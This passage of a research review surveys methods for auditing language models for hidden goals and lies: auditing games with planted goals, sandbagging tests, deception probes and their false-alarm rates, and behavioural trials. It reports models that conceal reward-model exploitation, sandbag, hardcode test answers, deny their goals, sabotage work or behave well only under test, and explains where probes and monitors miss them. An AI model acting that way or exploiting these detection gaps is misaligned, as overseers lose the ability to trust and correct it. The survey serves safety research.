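The answers differ only when the camera is misleading, which is when people most need the reporter. Adding such cases to the training data would make the problem worse, because the fooled graders would mark the true answer wrong.

The problem assumes that the AI has knowledge in a form that a reporter could translate. But an AI might predict the camera's images well by using many rules about pictures, none of which distinguishes a diamond from a picture of one. In that case, a better-trained reporter would not help, because the AI would have no hidden answer to report.

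Results from language models are encouraging but limited. Garg rechecked some published probes that predict whether a statement is true. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers judged Spanish–English translations with 97% accuracy, while a classifier trained on the wording alone scored 49%, no better than guessing. The activations therefore contain something about truth that carries over between subjects. But people know which of these statements are true, so a probe for what people believe would have done equally well.

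An audit should check whether the wording alone predicts a trait as well as a probe does. Garg also rechecked probes for a user's age, gender, education and social status. The probes were 94 to 98% accurate, but a classifier given only the text of the conversation scored 92 to 98%, so the probes' accuracy was no evidence that the model had inferred anything about the user.

### Searching for a planted goal

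Researchers can test auditing methods by planting a goal in a model and seeing whether auditors who don't know the goal can find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 with four teams. According to Anthropic, their model had learned to exploit systematic errors in reward models (the networks that grade a language model's answers during training) and to conceal that it did so. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found the goal, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to bring out the behaviour. The fourth team could only prompt the model and did not find the goal.

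This is good evidence for giving auditors wide access, but weaker evidence for reading activations, because the successful teams could also find clues in the training data.

The UK's AI Security Institute ran a similar game with models that sandbag, or perform below their ability on tests. Auditors who could only query the models did not identify the sandbaggers. Probes and sparse autoencoders were useful, but the institute found them fragile and easily confounded.

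Human teams cannot repeat a search once they know the answer, so it is hard to use them to compare tools. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. The investigator could chat with a model and use one extra tool, and a run counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses was right.

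The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using activations. It had a helper model write many different openings, which the target continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or changed activations helped with the easiest models, but on average they reduced success with the models trained most effectively against confessing. Sparse autoencoders made little difference on any type of model. Steering the models towards honesty cut success to 22.3%, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the investigator followed the false leads.

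Individual cases help explain the poor results for sparse autoencoders. For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the features pointed to AI governance, and the investigator succeeded in eight of 16 runs, up from one. Another model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that only produced the answers the tests expected. Its active features included a relevant one for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. A more capable investigator might have made better use of the same features.

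Sparse autoencoders have also done poorly when auditors know what to look for. In 2025 Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of request, while probes restricted to a few sparse autoencoder features did clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Sparse autoencoders are attractive mainly because they need no labels, so *AuditBench* was the more suitable test, and the benefit there was small.

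Hidden goals that develop naturally could be harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the narrow training used to plant a goal changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's activations, whereas a goal that developed over all of training might be more spread out.

### Probes for lies

An auditor could also ask a model whether it has a hidden goal and use a probe to check whether the denial is a lie. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a linear probe that caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work and found that the released code set the alarm threshold incorrectly. Correcting it lowered the catch rate on a role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%.

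When lies are rare, even a 1% false alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose 100 of 100,000 answers are lies. A probe with the corrected figures would catch 73 of the lies and also flag 999 honest answers, so about 93% of its alarms would be false.

Researchers often report a different measure, AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. A probe can have a high AUROC and still miss many lies when the false alarm rate is kept low. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a 2% false alarm rate, and 18.9% at a 1% rate. The runs came from Google's Gemini, but the activations came from another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts, so the probe was detecting something in the text, not a representation inside Gemini that the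 report was false.

There may also be no single signal to detect. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, repeatedly found a direction that separated deceptive from honest arguments, removed it, and looked for another. They found about 20 such directions in a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in some larger ones. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, report that their best general-purpose probe improved AUROC by only 0.032, compared with 0.108 when they chose the best probe for each type of deception with hindsight. An auditor looking for an unknown goal may not know which type to expect.

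Most of these tests used models that researchers had told to lie. Cooney and colleagues, at the AI Security Institute, trained 13 models to conceal something without a prompt telling them to. One treats every user as a woman, using feminine forms when it translates the user's sentences into French, but denies knowing the user's gender. The researchers checked that each model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief, then compared how well the detectors did on prompted and trained lies. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.50.

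| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| The 2025 probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, partly because the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in that reasoning. This problem is hard to avoid, because anyone who tests a lie detector must first establish what the tested model believes, which already requires some way to detect the lie. The tests therefore leave out lies that no method can yet detect.

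Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results by training larger probes, which can combine activations from several layers and many words, on about 153,000 transcripts. They tested the probes on seven models from Cooney and colleagues' study and one of their own, comparing false denials of a model's real goal with true denials of goals it didn't have. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, compared with a median of 0.75 for the better activation probes in the earlier study. The wording cannot explain these results, because the same denial can be a lie from one model and true from another.

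However, a much simpler method did about as well for these models. The researchers asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". This method had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the activation probe.

Probes had a clearer advantage in catching sabotage as it happened. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave AI agents a hidden side task and set each detector to flag 1% of innocent steps. Once the sabotage began, their best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps than a monitor that read the agent's actions did. The monitor could not see the agent's reasoning, and the researchers set the thresholds on the same runs they used for scoring.

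The most important result for audits comes from the model they trained themselves. When its instructions identify the user as a business customer, it steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so. With free users it behaves like the original model. The probe's performance depended on which kind of user asked about the goal:

| User | AUROC | False denials caught | False alarms |
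|---|---|---|---|
| Business customer | 0.997 | 94% | 2% |
| Free user | 0.75 | 2% | 2% |

An auditor who questioned the model only as a free user would conclude that it had no hidden goal, although the same model would pursue that goal with business customers. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different persona with free users, one that "believes" it has no such goal. If so, the denial would be sincere, and a perfect lie detector should not flag it.

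### Audits without activations

Two methods from the theorems need only an agent's choices, so an outside auditor could use them on a system whose weights are private. Richens and colleagues recover a transition model by giving the agent many pairs of alternatives, and they suggest using this method to audit agents that know more about their surroundings than their supervisors do. Lu and colleagues certify one transition at a time.

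The number of questions is the first obstacle. With goals of depth n, the basic recovery procedure needs about n questions for each probability. The experiment's small world of 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities, so goals of depth 50 would require about 100,000 questions. An auditor could instead halve the range of possible switching points with each question, which would take about six questions per probability, or 12,000 in all.

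A household robot needs a far larger model. Suppose 20 yes-or-no facts describe a kitchen, such as whether the kettle is full and whether the tap is running. These facts can combine in about a million ways. If the robot can take ten actions in each case, and each action has only two possible results, the auditor has to estimate about 10.5 million probabilities. At 100 questions per probability, this would take over a billion questions, or 33 years at one per second. If each question instead halved the range of possible values, the audit would take about 73 million questions and just over two years. Software copies could answer in parallel, but each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the total number of questions.

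Certification is practical if only a few transitions matter. Lu and colleagues used goals of depth 100 in their maze, which require 100 questions per transition, so an auditor could check ten critical steps with 1,000 questions. They call the result a "scoped audit". If a transition fails, the auditor cannot tell whether the agent has a wrong model or plans badly.

Neither method solves the diamond problem. Certification requires the auditor to know the true probability already. Recovery doesn't, but it requires the auditor to state goals in terms of the real state of the world and the agent to interpret them the same way. An agent that took "keep the diamond safe" to mean "keep a diamond on camera" would reveal only how the camera image changes, even if the diamond itself were gone.

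Both methods also start from a known goal, so they cannot rule out a hidden one. Richens and colleagues group recovery with planning, which works out a policy from a goal and a world model, and inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a goal from a policy and a world model. Recovery works out the world model from a policy and a goal. If an agent had a hidden preference for sounding its horn, the auditor would mistake that preference for information about the door.

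### When the goal is tacit

All the detectors described above look for a model's knowledge of its own goal or of its lie. A model with a tacit goal might have neither kind of knowledge. For example, a shopping assistant might steer people towards one manufacturer by listing that company's products first, describing their features more fully, and recalling more complaints about rival products. Each habit could have come from a different part of its training, and the assistant might have no internal representation of favouring the company. In that case, it would not be lying if it denied having a favourite.

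Some planted behaviours may already be like this. Cooney and colleagues report that the team behind the sandbagging game wrote that its models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a model that deliberately underperforms on maths questions. The probe separated its false denials from true ones with an AUROC of only 0.63, which rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the behaviour. The researchers think that without the example the model may not have believed it had the goal. These behaviours show how a model could act on a goal that it doesn't represent when asked about it, though nobody has shown that their mechanisms have no separable parts.

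A short calculation shows how much this weakens a clean result. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has a certain hidden goal. The probe flags 2% of true denials, and it flags 94% of false ones if the goal is represented in a way it can detect. If the goal is tacit, the probe flags only the usual 2%. Let $s$ be the probability that the goal, if it exists, is of the detectable kind. The probability of a clean result from a model that has the goal is

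$$c = 0.06\,s + 0.98\,(1-s)$$

and after a clean result, the probability that the model has the goal is

$$\frac{0.1\,c}{0.1\,c + 0.9 \times 0.98}$$

If every such goal were detectable, the suspicion would fall from 10% to 0.7%. It would fall only to 5.6% if half were detectable, and to 9.1% if one in ten were. More accurate probes would barely change the last two figures. The auditor would need better evidence about $s$, but very little exists, because tests of lie detectors include only beliefs that researchers have verified.

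Most of the evidence would therefore have to come from behaviour in many different situations. The shopping assistant's bias would show up in a large enough sample of its recommendations, whatever caused it. If a model behaves well in 3,000 independent trials, an auditor can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about one case in 1,000, but only in situations like those in the trials. Anthropic has trained three models to sabotage its own work, for example by deleting data. They generally behave normally in other settings, so any number of trials in those settings could miss the sabotage.

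Models that recognise tests create the same problem. Cooney and colleagues cite cases of strategic behaviour during evaluations, and warn that a capable model might tell easily detected lies in a test and save subtler ones for after it. They know of no direct study of this in lie detection. If a model did this, a limit calculated from 3,000 trials would describe only how it behaves when it recognises a trial.

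Probes and behavioural tests have different weaknesses, which gives some reason for optimism. Cooney and colleagues suggest that the most dangerous models may need to be aware of their goals in many contexts to pursue a consistent plan without being caught. Such a model would need to represent its goal, and a probe could find that representation. A model with a purely tacit goal has no basis for hiding it during a test, so ordinary trials are more likely to reveal it.

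A model could still escape both, without representing a goal or intending to deceive anyone, if training had given it a habit of behaving well whenever a situation resembled a test. It could acquire this habit if developers corrected bad behaviour only in their test scenarios. Auditors would then have to study the model in real use. They may get more opportunity to do so, since in late 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of the nonprofit evaluator METR access similar to its own employees', and OpenAI agreed to embed assessors from four outside organisations.
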